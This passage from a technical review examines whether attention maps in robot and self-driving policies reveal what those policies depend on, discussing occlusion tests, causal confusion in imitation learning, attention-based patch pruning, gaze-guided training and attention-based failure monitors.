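The model's other inputs may explain this. It receives past images, the vehicle's own state and navigation commands, and the attention maps include left and right cameras, but the edits changed only the front image. A car moving straight at a steady speed will usually keep doing so for a few seconds, so the model could predict much of the path from the vehicle's state alone. The upper third of the image may also show distant vehicles, traffic lights or the bend of the road, so the two parts of the image may be redundant.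 Yao and colleagues did not report a test with the whole front image removed, or with the other inputs withheld.

The average may also hide rare but serious errors. If removing the lower part made no difference in 99% of scenes but added a metre to the error in the remaining 1%, the average would rise by only 1 cm. Those few scenes could be the ones with a pedestrian in the road. Likewise, the 2 mm average for the sky could come from a one-metre change in one scene out of 500. Reporting the largest changes, or the number of collisions with each version of the image, would show whether such errors occur.

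Path error isn't a direct measure of dependence either. If the correct path goes straight ahead and editing the image moves the plan from 0.77 m left of it to 0.77 m right of it, the error stays the same even though the plan has moved by more than 1.5 m. Comparing the model's plan on the edited image with its plan on the original would avoid this problem.

When the upper third of the image was masked, the driving model's attention moved to road boundaries, lane markings, vehicles and signs. If the model still had tokens for the masked area, this shift suggests that its attention on the sky depends on what those patches look like and not only on their position. In the household policy that Larchenko and colleagues examined, by contrast, the bright patches in the attention maps stayed in the same places whatever the cameras showed.

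### Four combinations of attention and dependence

A region can receive much or little attention, and a policy can depend on it strongly or weakly. There are examples of all four combinations, although some are imperfect.

| Attention | Dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Robot and target objects in OpenVLA |
| High | Low | Sky in Discrete-WAM |
| Low | High | Third and fourth action tokens in π0.5 |
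| Low | Low | Details of the background in OpenVLA |

Shi and colleagues found that most of OpenVLA's attention to the image fell on the robot and target objects, and that removing either sharply reduced success. A heatmap of this policy would therefore have highlighted regions it depended on. The comparison is inexact because the attention figure comes from one task suite, while the drops in success are averages over four.

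For the same policy, the background is an example of low attention and low dependence, with qualifications. It probably received little attention per patch but not in total, and the policy tolerated a coarse mosaic there much better than solid black, so the table lists only the background's details.

The driving model is the clearest case in which researchers measured both attention to a background region and dependence on it, and found high attention with low dependence. However, the evidence for high attention is a set of heatmaps, with no figure for the sky's share, and the evidence for low dependence is an average error.

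The most worrying case for anyone who checks a policy with heatmaps is when the policy depends heavily on something it pays little attention to, because the heatmap won't show that dependence. The π0.5 example, from the token edits by Zheng and colleagues, concerns planned movements, not parts of the image. For image regions, the nearest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who blocked attention from OpenVLA's action tokens to the image. A map of that attention would have been completely dark, but the policy still succeeded in some trials, perhaps from memory or with image information from the prompt tokens.

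The gripper could belong in either row with high dependence, because *LIBERO-VPro* shows that masking it causes many failures but doesn't measure how much attention it receives. To place it, researchers would have to measure that attention in each camera view and then mask the gripper in the same policy and scenes.

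## When does dependence on the right object count as causal understanding?

Suppose covering the cup in a camera image changes a robot's planned grasp, but covering the wall does not. Then the cup's pixels are a cause of the policy's output. The causes of a successful grasp, however, include the cup's position, width and slipperiness. A policy can respond to the cup's pixels without responding correctly to any of these.

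Causal understanding requires more than a change in the action. If the scene changes from s to s′, and I′ is the camera's image of the changed scene, then the policy's action π(I′) should satisfy

π(I′) ≈ a*(s′)

where a*(s′) is an action that succeeds in the new scene. Painting over the cup in the image leaves the real cup where it was, so the right action stays the same. The change in action that reveals dependence is therefore usually an error, and it says little about whether the policy would adjust correctly if the cup itself changed.

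### Filtering the attention of a driving network

In an early study of driving, *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested which attended regions influenced a network's output. They trained the network to predict steering from a front camera, with attention weights on a grid of 10 by 20 image cells. They expected some of the attention to be irrelevant to the final decision. For example, the network might attend to trees and bushes where road signs often stand, because only its later layers determine whether a sign is there.

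To filter the map, they drew 500 random points, with more of them where attention was high, and grouped neighbouring points into blobs. They then set the pixels of one blob at a time to zero and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. They removed the blobs that had no effect, which made up 62% of all blobs on one dataset and 58% on another.

The exact percentages depend on how large a change must be to count. Masking blobs one at a time can also miss redundant evidence, such as lane markings on both sides of the road. Because the test measures lost accuracy, it could discard a blob even if masking it changes the steering, as long as the steering is no less accurate on average.

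The remaining blobs affect the network's output, which is what "causal" means in the paper's title. Kim and Canny did not test whether the network should also rely on them to steer. Their later work with others, listed in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), covers explanations in words (2018) and driving models that take advice (2020).

### The brake light on the dashboard

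*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that would pass Kim and Canny's filter for the wrong reason. In this thought experiment, two identical networks learn from recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the road ahead and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians.

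Covering the light would change the first network's action, so an occlusion map that highlights the light would be faithful. But the light is an effect of braking, and the network treats it as the cause.

Tests on recorded drives hardly reveal the mistake. Suppose a recording of 10,000 frames contains ten stretches of braking, and the light lags the brake by one frame. A policy that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.8% of the time. On the road, the policy never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the brake is applied.

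The brake light is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the same effect in simulation, using MountainCar (a simple driving problem), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and three Atari games. They added the previous action to the policy's input. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or never did as well. In Pong, the extra information lowered the error on unseen demonstrations but also lowered the score in actual play.

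They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the policy without them.

Their remedy is to train one network for every possible answer to the question of which inputs matter. A list G contains a 1 for each input variable the policy may use and a 0 for each one it may not. The network computes

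action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X holds the input variables, and training picks a new G at random each time. With 30 variables there are 2³⁰ possible lists, or about a billion. To find a good one, the researchers let policies with different lists act and recorded their rewards, using a simple linear model to estimate each variable's contribution. Alternatively, they asked the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagreed.

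When guided by rewards, the method found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts. In the Atari games Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy that never had the extra number on its screen. Asking the expert instead did not work in the Atari games.

The method needs variables that separate causes from irrelevant cues. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's variables together, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method was guided by rewards, and from −140 to −165 when it was guided by expert answers. A patch token in a robot policy can also mix an object's colour, shape and position, so selecting patches would not separate those features. De Haan and colleagues note that they validated the method only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

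### Policies that copy the previous action

A policy can learn to copy the previous action even if its input doesn't explicitly include that action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues gave imitators the joint positions of simulated robots at two successive moments, from which a network can work out the last movement. They measured how well the nine previous actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

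Even so, the second observation improved performance in five of the six tasks, because it also reveals how fast the joints are moving. Removing everything related to the previous action would discard this useful information. Wen and colleagues trained the policy to discard information about the previous action unless the correct next action also contains it. In Hopper, this raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A version without this exception reached only 322, though it did about as well as the full method in two other tasks. With camera images as input, the improvement was not significant.

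Removing one cue can also make the policy rely on another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that a flight policy copied its last velocity command and, when that command was withheld, used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary the starting state to find out which variables to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a variable that influences the expert, but they tested it on only two simple control tasks.

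Newer policies do not always copy past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which policies rely too little on the relationship between past and future actions. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a policy with access to past observations avoided catastrophic failure when it predicted long sequences of actions, but still did much worse than one that received the true state of the task.

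One of their experiments shows that even learning the right variable may not be enough. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password, so it needed to know how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers added a training objective that made the vision encoder predict this number. Its predictions improved on unseen demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Mark and colleagues blame the training data, which contained too few histories in which a robot makes and corrects mistakes. The encoder had apparently learned to predict the number from cues that were reliable only in the demonstrations.

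### Colour, place and identity of a cup

An occlusion test covers a region, but a region contains several features. Suppose a robot learned to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup was always red and always stood near the left edge of the table. It could have learned to reach for anything red, for whatever stands in the usual place, or for a cup. Here is how three such invented policies would respond to different edits, with the instruction "pick up the cup" unchanged:

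| Edit | Policy that looks for red | Policy that looks in the usual place | Policy that looks for a cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the cup with table-coloured paint | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Make the cup blue | Stops | Grasps the cup | Grasps the cup |
| Move the cup 10 cm | Grasps the cup | Stops | Grasps the cup |
| Replace the cup with a red ball | Grasps the ball | Grasps the ball | Stops |

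Hiding the cup stops all three policies because it removes colour, place and identity at once. The other edits separate these cues, but it is hard to tell why a robot has stopped, so adding a second object makes the result clearer. If there is a red object elsewhere on the table, a policy that looks for red should reach for it instead of the blue cup. Placing a cup next to the ball gives the robot a correct object to choose.

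The robot that grasped a can of soup when Zhou and colleagues told it to fetch salad dressing failed a test of identity.

Features can be redundant, just as two camera views of the same cup can be. A policy that can find the cup by either its colour or its position fails only when both change.

Recent work on VLAs suggests that such shortcuts are a practical problem. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that a policy can identify its task from the viewpoint, the background or an object's colour, and that it follows such a cue even when the cue conflicts with the instruction. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe policies that carry out the usual operation on a familiar object even after the verb in the instruction changes, and that may lift the gripper after it has closed on nothing. They warn that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise success without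 removing the shortcuts.

Attention that tracks an object isn't enough to show causal understanding either. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), π0.5's attention for an object's name follows the object when it moves, but according to the paper's title, instruction shortcuts override visual grounding. A test of whether a policy uses an object's location therefore has to record where the robot's hand goes.

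### Claims about game-playing agents

Video games make it easy to change one feature while leaving the rest of the scene intact, which helps researchers test explanations of an agent's behaviour. In a survey by Atrey and colleagues, all 46 claims collected treated a bright region on an influence or attention map as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Some of these explanations were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

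They recommend stating such a claim in three parts: which object is bright on the map, what the agent has learned about it, and what the agent does as a result. An experimenter can then change the object and check the other two parts. They tested three hypotheses of their own, which came from watching agents play, so their results don't directly refute the 46 published claims.

Besides the tunnel in Breakout and the score in Amidar, they examined Amidar's enemies. Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the influence maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, however, an enemy's brightness was at most weakly correlated with its distance from the player, and moving the enemies had no clear effect on their brightness.

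For one enemy, the evidence is less conclusive than Atrey and colleagues suggest. During normal play, its brightness fell slightly with distance, with a slope of −0.008 that was unlikely to be due to chance. When they moved the enemy, the slope was −0.011 but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the experiment could not rule out a weak effect of the size seen in normal play.

They conclude that such maps are useful for exploring hypotheses, not for explaining behaviour. Robotics benchmarks such as LIBERO-VPro now edit scenes in a similar way.

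### When the background is evidence

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports a drastic drop in performance after a mild change to the environment, and argues that only the shape and location of the target cube should determine the robot's next action. This is reasonable if the cube always lies at the same height, but in other tasks the robot needs information from its surroundings.

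Suppose a camera looks straight down at a cup on a table. A cup 8 cm wide and 100 cm away looks as wide as a 7.2 cm cup 90 cm away, because 8/100 = 7.2/90. If cups vary in size, the robot can't tell from a cup's apparent width whether the table is 10 cm higher. It can tell from the table's edges, since a table of known size looks 11% larger at the shorter distance. The table's height is a cause of success, because a gripper that goes to the wrong height will miss the cup or hit the table.

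A good policy uses the table's height to place its grasp, so covering the table should change the grasp, even if a study counts the table as background. A researcher can test whether the policy uses the table correctly by raising the table 10 cm and checking that the grasp also rises 10 cm. Changing only the tablecloth should leave the grasp as it was. If every high table in training had a blue cloth, the policy might have learned to judge height by the cloth, which appears in the same image patches as the table. It would then fail one or both tests.

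A poster can help a policy work out the camera's position, but it is not itself a cause of success the way the table's height is. Whether relying on the poster counts as a fault depends on whether anyone is likely to move it.

### Learned causality scores in a 2026 planner

Some systems are designed so that their attention favors causally relevant objects. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) presents COMET, a planner that learns by trial and error and searches through imagined futures. A separate network divides each image into "slots", ideally one for each object and one for the background. COMET gives slot k a causality score αₖ between 0 and 1, using a form of attention introduced by Nishimoto and Matsubara.

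Two parts of COMET use these scores. One proposes actions, and the other predicts the value of a situation, meaning the reward still to come. In each part, a special token collects information from the slots, and the score multiplies its attention weight:

adjusted weight ∝ attention weight × αₖ

If a monster and a piece of background both have an attention weight of 0.3, but the monster's score is 0.3 and the background's is 0.9, the background's final weight is three times the monster's.

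COMET learns the scores while learning to predict rewards and choose actions, and it never changes an object to measure that object's effect. Vakhitov and colleagues therefore say readers should treat the scores as "learned object-relevance weights", not as independently identified causal effects.

In many of Vakhitov and colleagues' examples, the agent and the target get the highest scores. But in an object-pushing task, a background object gets a higher score near the end of one attempt, in the part of the model that predicts value. In a shooting game, a background object gets a high score in both parts of the model. The researchers call these background scores incorrect.

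That judgement may be right, but the pictures alone can't establish it. In the shooting game, a background slot may help the agent work out where it is. In the robot-arm tasks, the slots sometimes merge the cube with the background, so a high score for such a slot could reflect the cube.

Replacing the slot's contents with background from another moment of the game would show whether COMET's choices depend on the background in that slot. If they do, changing the background in the game itself, while leaving the monsters and the agent where they are, would show whether that dependence helps or hurts. Even a high score for the right object would not show which of its features COMET uses, because one score covers the colour, position and identity of everything in the slot.

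## What does it prove when attention maps help to improve or monitor a policy?

Researchers have used attention maps to raise robots' success rates and to stop failing robots early. Neither should work if the maps had no connection with behaviour, so these results are the strongest practical argument for taking background attention seriously. One possible explanation is that attention on the background causes errors and correcting it removes them. But a correction could also help for an unrelated reason, and attention may change along with whatever is going wrong without causing it.

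### Deleting patches that draw stray attention

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTP*, delete distracting image patches while a policy runs, without retraining it. DTP stands for Distracting Token Pruning. At each step, the method takes the attention from the instruction tokens to the image patches and averages it over heads and a few selected layers. It smooths the resulting map, lowers the values in the corners, and treats the highest-scoring patches as the important region. It then maps the attention from the action token over all layers. A patch v outside the important region counts as distracting if

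A(v) > τ · a_max

where A(v) is the attention that v receives from the action token, a_max is the highest attention on any patch inside the important region, and τ is a tolerance fixed for each model. The policy then predicts the action again without the distracting patches.

For SpatialVLA, a model that also encodes 3D positions, τ was 0.5. If the highest attention weight in the important region were 0.04, the method would delete every patch outside that region with a weight above 0.02. For Nora, which has only 64 image patches, τ was 1.22 and the method deleted at most two patches. In the third model, UniVLA, the instruction comes before the image and can't attend to it, so Li and colleagues chose the important region by the similarity between instruction and patch vectors.

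The table shows average success on four simulated tasks with a WidowX robot arm, such as putting a spoon on a towel.

| Model | Nothing deleted | Random patches | Random patches outside the important region | DTP without smoothing and corner correction | DTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 29.2% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 29.2% | 37.5% |
| Nora | 6.2% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| UniVLA | 68.7% | 53.1% | 62.5% | 67.7% | 74.0% |

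DTP improved all three models, but the gains are small in absolute terms. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but the success rates on single tasks are multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 trials per task and 96 per model. If so, DTP added 8 successes for SpatialVLA and 5 each for Nora and UniVLA. Any one of these gains could easily be due to chance. If the trials were independent, a combined difference of at least 18 successes in 288 would occur about 7% of the time even if DTP had no effect.

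Results on other tasks make it more likely that the effect is real. On the four LIBERO suites, Nora's success rate rose by 0.2, 1.4, 2.6 and 6.6 percentage points, with the largest gain on the long tasks of LIBERO-10. With a second simulated robot, SpatialVLA and Nora gained between 1.0 and 2.5 points.

The random deletions show that removing patches at random doesn't help. They would be a better control if they removed as many patches as DTP did, but Li and colleagues don't report the number. On the tasks with the second robot, random deletion cut Nora's success from 48.7% to 10.5%. Losing two of 64 patches seems unlikely to do so much damage, so the control may have deleted more than that.

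Random deletion outside the important region also lowered success, so the policies needed some of those patches. The "unimportant" region is therefore not the same as the background. For SpatialVLA, it makes up 57% of the image. It may often include the gripper, since Luo and colleagues found that attention from instruction tokens doesn't reliably cover the robot arm.

DTP's gain also depends on a rule that doesn't come from attention. Without the smoothing and the corner correction, SpatialVLA had the same success rate on each of the four tasks as with nothing deleted. An attention sink in a corner may be the reason. If the instruction tokens attend to the sink, it becomes part of the important region and raises a_max so much that no patch outside the region exceeds the limit. The corner correction excludes such a patch because a researcher decided that corners rarely matter.

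Even a reliable gain wouldn't prove that the deleted patches showed something distracting, because deleting a patch also shifts its attention weight to other tokens. Zheng and colleagues found with π0.5's start token that removing a token's contribution can raise success even if the token carries almost no information about the scene. The CogACT experiment also showed that high attention alone doesn't identify harmful patches.

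### Attention in failed attempts

Li and colleagues also compared successful and failed attempts with no patches deleted. They added up the attention on all patches outside the important region and found that the total was significantly higher in failed attempts for all three models. The gap was widest in the middle of an attempt, when the robot grasps and moves the object. They suggest that attention to irrelevant regions may be a fundamental source of failure.

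The timing also fits the opposite explanation, that attention scatters because the grasp has already failed. As with the Nuisance Mass Ratio, comparing only the frames before the first mistake would help rule this out.

Pooling different tasks could also produce the gap. SpatialVLA succeeded in 12.5% of attempts to put a spoon on a towel and 58.3% of attempts to put an aubergine in a basket, so any extra stray attention in the spoon scene would count mostly towards the failures. The comparison should therefore use attempts at the same task from similar starting positions.

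### Editing only the regions that change the action

An earlier method, BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"), chose regions by their measured effect instead of their attention weight (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024, *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*). It uses GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, to identify objects and surfaces in the camera image that are irrelevant to the task. It then blurs each irrelevant object, or adds noise to each irrelevant surface, and measures how far the planned movement shifts. Editing software paints out the object or recolours the surface only if the shift is at least 2 mm for an object or 1 mm for a surface.

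In tests on a physical robot arm in a toy kitchen, Octo, a small VLA, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials when the scene was clean. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA restored it. Painting out every irrelevant object did not restore it, and neither did choosing which objects to paint out with Grad-CAM, computed from attention weights and their gradients.

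In one trial, BYOVLA removed a towel, an orange and a doughnut but left a knife and a cup, and the robot succeeded. When BYOVLA also removed the knife and cup, the robot failed. Hancock and colleagues suspect that Octo, the robot's policy, was accustomed to cluttered scenes from its training images, and that removing so many objects made the scene less familiar.

Measuring the effect first had no clear advantage with OpenVLA. In 15 trials per condition, clutter lowered success at putting an aubergine in a pot from 100% to 60%. BYOVLA and the version that painted out everything irrelevant each recovered 20 to 25 percentage points.

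BYOVLA tests whether the policy depends on a region before editing it, so its gains are better evidence that a particular region was misleading the policy. Octo's random sampling could still push a region past the threshold by chance, although Hancock and colleagues averaged five samples to make this less likely. DTP doesn't measure dependence, but it easily could by recording how much the action changes when it deletes a patch and comparing this with the effect of deleting a less attended patch nearby.

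### Training attention to follow human gaze

Other researchers change attention during training. Koo and colleagues added registers, and FocusVLA gave the image its own softmax. In both cases, success rose and the attention maps became cleaner, but neither method specified which image regions the policy should attend to.

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, do tell it. They use a network that predicts where a person watching the scene would look, and convert its prediction into a share for each image patch. They then train π0 with the loss

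loss = action loss + λ · KL(G ‖ S)

where G is the predicted gaze, S is the attention from a summary of the instruction to the patches, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is 0 when the two match. The policy needs no gaze prediction once training is over, unlike the one from Zhou and colleagues, which sees a crosshair on the image.

On LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot must pick up a bowl from various places, the success rate rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. The share of predicted gaze that fell on the ten most attended patches rose from 19% to 51%. Averaged over four LIBERO suites, the success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%.

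Pani and Yang also trained policies on LIBERO-Spatial with other targets for the attention.

| Target for the attention | Success on LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9% |
| Predicted gaze, from video | 95.5% |
| Predicted gaze, after training the predictor on people who watched the simulations | 94.8% |
| Predicted gaze from DeepGaze, which uses single images | 86.3% |
| Equal attention on every patch | 57.1% |

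(The ten task scores listed for DeepGaze average 87.4%, not 86.3%, but this doesn't change the conclusion.)

The even target shows that not every attention penalty helps, but it isn't a neutral control because it discourages the policy from focusing on anything. DeepGaze is a better comparison because its maps also have distinct peaks. It brought almost no gain, so the location of the peaks seems to matter. One of the paper's example maps is labeled "perturbed gaze", but the caption refers to the alternatives above. A stricter control would use gaze maps from other scenes, which have the same shape but peak in the wrong places.

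The result looks less general when the scores are broken down by task. Two of the ten bowl positions, next to the plate and on a wooden cabinet, account for about 84% of the net gain. Success fell by 8.7 points for the bowl on a cookie box and by 6.7 points for the bowl in a drawer. Success for the bowl next to the plate rose from 50% to 100%, but it also rose to 70.7% with the even target, which lowered success on most other tasks. The ordinary policy may have learned this task so badly that many changes to training would have helped.

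The gains depended on the strength of the penalty, λ, and came with λ = 0.001. With λ = 0.01, average success was 82.2%, about the same as without gaze, and with λ = 10 it was 41.6%. Pani and Yang conclude that gaze works best as gentle guidance.

It is less certain that the attention weights themselves produced the gain. The gaze target averages predictions over earlier and later frames, so it gives the policy information about where the action will happen. Matching the target requires the network to learn image features that identify those places. The action tokens can use these better features regardless of what the instruction's attention looks like.

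The paper reports gains on a physical robot, such as a rise from 32% to 44% for putting a cube on a plate, but its supplement states that the researchers have not yet evaluated the method on one.

### Training on objects without a gaze target

A policy's attention can become more focused even if no part of the loss refers to attention. In *ReconVLA* (AAAI 2026), Song, Zhou and colleagues trained a VLA to provide features from which a second network can reconstruct the part of the image that contains the target object. They tested it in a setting it had not seen in training, on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row.

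| Training | Tasks completed in a row, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 3.36 |
| Reconstruct the whole image | 3.42 |
| Reconstruct the target region | 3.85 |
| Reconstruct the target region, with extra pretraining | 3.95 |

With 500 attempts each, the difference between 3.42 and 3.85 is too large to be chance, but the differences of 0.06 and 0.10 could be. So it matters which region the policy learns to reconstruct. On the hardest task, stacking blocks, success rose from 59.3% to 79.5%.

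Song and colleagues credit better visual attention for ReconVLA's performance. Their evidence is a set of example maps in which the ordinary policy's attention is scattered and ReconVLA's is on the target. The training acts on features, so the sharper attention may be a by-product of learning to represent the target in detail. When the researchers instead made the policy write out the target's coordinates before acting, it completed only 0.63 tasks in a row on average, so forcing a policy to locate the object doesn't always help it act.

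In *GuidedVLA* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026), Jia, Yang and colleagues trained individual attention heads for separate purposes. They describe attention that drifts over background regions and varies between heads, and infer that the part of a VLA that generates actions "does not learn a stable, causal understanding of the task". Attention maps alone can't support that inference, but the paper's experiments provide some useful comparisons.

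They added extra heads to π0. The loss for the object head is the negative logarithm of the attention it puts on the target object, so moving attention there from anywhere else, including text tokens, lowers the loss. A skill head learns to identify the current stage of the task, such as moving or sweeping. A depth head can attend only to features from a network that estimates distances. The table shows success on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the scenes of LIBERO in seven ways.

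| Policy | Changed background | Changed object layout | Changed camera position | All seven kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 82.8% | 69.6% | 62.3% | 68.2% |
| With object head | 86.9% | 77.4% | 71.7% | 73.4% |
| With skill head | 83.0% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| With depth head | 83.4% | 72.8% | 68.1% | 71.7% |
| With all three | 89.0% | 79.9% | 73.7% | 75.4% |

Overall, the object head added 5.2 points, while the other two heads, which were not guided toward objects, added 4.3 and 3.5. Most of the object head's gain could therefore come from something all three share, such as extra capacity or a richer training signal. Adding the same heads without guidance would measure the effect of the extra capacity.

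The results differ more when the background changes, with the object head adding 4.1 points, the skill head 0.2 and the depth head 0.6. This pattern is expected if attention to objects makes a policy less sensitive to its background, and it is more specific evidence than a higher average. But the object head's gain was larger for changes in layout and camera position, so lower sensitivity to the background explains only part of its benefit.

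### Warning of failure

A monitor doesn't need attention to cause failure. It only needs attention to look different when a policy is about to fail. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, built such a monitor, whose name stands for Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring. Whenever the policy plans a movement, the monitor computes a map of attention weighted by gradients, which emphasizes patches with more influence on the predicted action. It then adds up the attention on each object:

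share of object o = Σ over patches p of aₚ · cₚₒ

where aₚ is the attention on patch p and cₚₒ is the fraction of the patch that the object covers. The monitor reduces these shares to four numbers: the attention on the objects named in the instruction, on the most attended other object, on the remaining objects, and on the gripper. Background attention has no number of its own.

The monitor compares the four numbers over time with those from a successful run. Robots work at different speeds, so it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to fit another while keeping the order of events. It checks whether the run still resembles the beginning of the successful one, and whether the complete sequence has appeared. If either comparison stays abnormal for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot. The researchers used only successful runs to set the limits for what counts as abnormal,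 with a target of mistakenly stopping about 5% of successful runs.

They tested four policies on ten simulated kitchen tasks, each with 13 rewordings of the instruction. All four policies succeeded with the original wording. With the new wording, success ranged from 48% for OpenVLA to 92% for π0.5. A run ended when the robot succeeded or after 20 seconds. (The UniVLA here is a different model from the one in the experiments with DTP.)

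| Policy | Failed runs | Stopped by OGAM | Stopped by a monitor of movements | Median time of OGAM's stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67 | 87% | 72% | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15 | 87% | 80% | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 25 | 96% | 100% | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 | 100% | 100% | 5.0 s |

OGAM stopped 106 of the 118 failed runs and between 3% and 5% of the successful ones. When Darwish and colleagues applied the same procedure to the robot's movements instead of its attention, it stopped about 96 failed runs. Nearly all of the difference comes from OpenVLA. For the other three policies, monitoring attention worked at most slightly better than monitoring movement. The simplest attention signal, the share of attention on the named objects, stopped only 40% to 82% of failures.

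The comparison doesn't include a simple timer as a baseline. Every failed run lasts the full 20 seconds, so a timer that stopped any run lasting longer than 95% of the successful ones would catch all the failures and, like OGAM, wrongly stop 5% of the successes. Any advantage OGAM has over this timer must come from stopping failures sooner, and how much sooner depends on how long successful runs take.

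In another test, Darwish and colleagues gave OpenVLA 87 new instructions made by recombining actions and objects. It followed none of them, but in 23 runs it moved to an object the instruction named. Early in those runs, the median attention on that object was 26%, compared with 6% in the other runs. So attention gave some indication of where the robot would go.

Attention on the right object didn't guarantee success. In most of the failures that OGAM didn't detect, the policy attended to the right object, but the robot missed it. Unusual attention didn't always lead to failure either. Some of the false stops occurred because attention moved from the gripper to the target a second earlier than in the reference run, although the robot later succeeded.

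### Why a warning sign need not be a cause

In an invented example with about the same accuracy as OGAM, a robot attempts 100 tasks. It fails 40 because it misunderstands the instruction, and succeeds at the other 60. Its attention strays from the named object in 36 of the failures and 3 of the successes. A monitor that stops the robot whenever its attention strays would catch 90% of the failures and interrupt 5% of the successes.

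Now suppose an engineer forces the attention onto the named object in every run, but the robot still misunderstands 40 instructions. If the misunderstanding reaches the action by another route, such as through the instruction tokens, the robot will still fail 40 times. The monitor was accurate because the misunderstanding affected both the attention and the movement. After the engineer's change, the monitor would miss these failures because the attention would look normal in every run.

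This explanation is plausible because OGAM's tests changed only the wording and kept the scene and starting positions the same. A policy that picks the wrong task because of a rewording will move towards the wrong object and probably attend to it too. Darwish and colleagues note the debate over what attention means and test only whether it gives a useful warning. They don't claim that it explains the failures.

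### Controls that would isolate attention

To show that attention caused a gain, an experiment should change the attention weights and as little else as possible. For DTP, researchers could leave every patch in place and move the weight from the distracting patches to the important region. In a control run, they would move the same amount of weight to other patches outside that region. If only the move to the important region raised the success rate, the gain would depend on where the attention went, and not just on the removal of a sink. They could also keep the weights and replace the distracting patches' value vectors with ones from another scene, which should change the success rate if the harm came from what those patches showed.

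Swapping attention weights between policies would be a strong test of whether they explain the benefit of training with gaze. Researchers would run the policy trained without gaze, but replace its attention weights at each step with those the gaze-trained policy computes for the same image. If the success rate rose, the new attention weights would be responsible, since a mismatch between two networks is unlikely to improve performance by accident. The opposite swap is harder to interpret, because attention weights from another network might disrupt any policy. Researchers could estimate this disruption by giving the gaze-trained policy the attention weights of a second gaze-trained policy that started from a different random initialization.

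Another control would give the policy the same gaze information without constraining its attention. A small extra network could learn to predict the gaze map from the policy's image features, and the researchers would discard it after training. If a policy trained this way improved as much as the one from Pani and Yang, the benefit would come from better features.

A monitor requires a different test. Researchers could let the robot continue after each alarm and, in a random half of the cases, move its attention back to the named object. If the corrected runs succeeded more often than the uncorrected ones, the stray attention would be part of the cause of failure. If they failed just as often, the alarm would still be useful for stopping the robot, but something else would have to be causing the failures.
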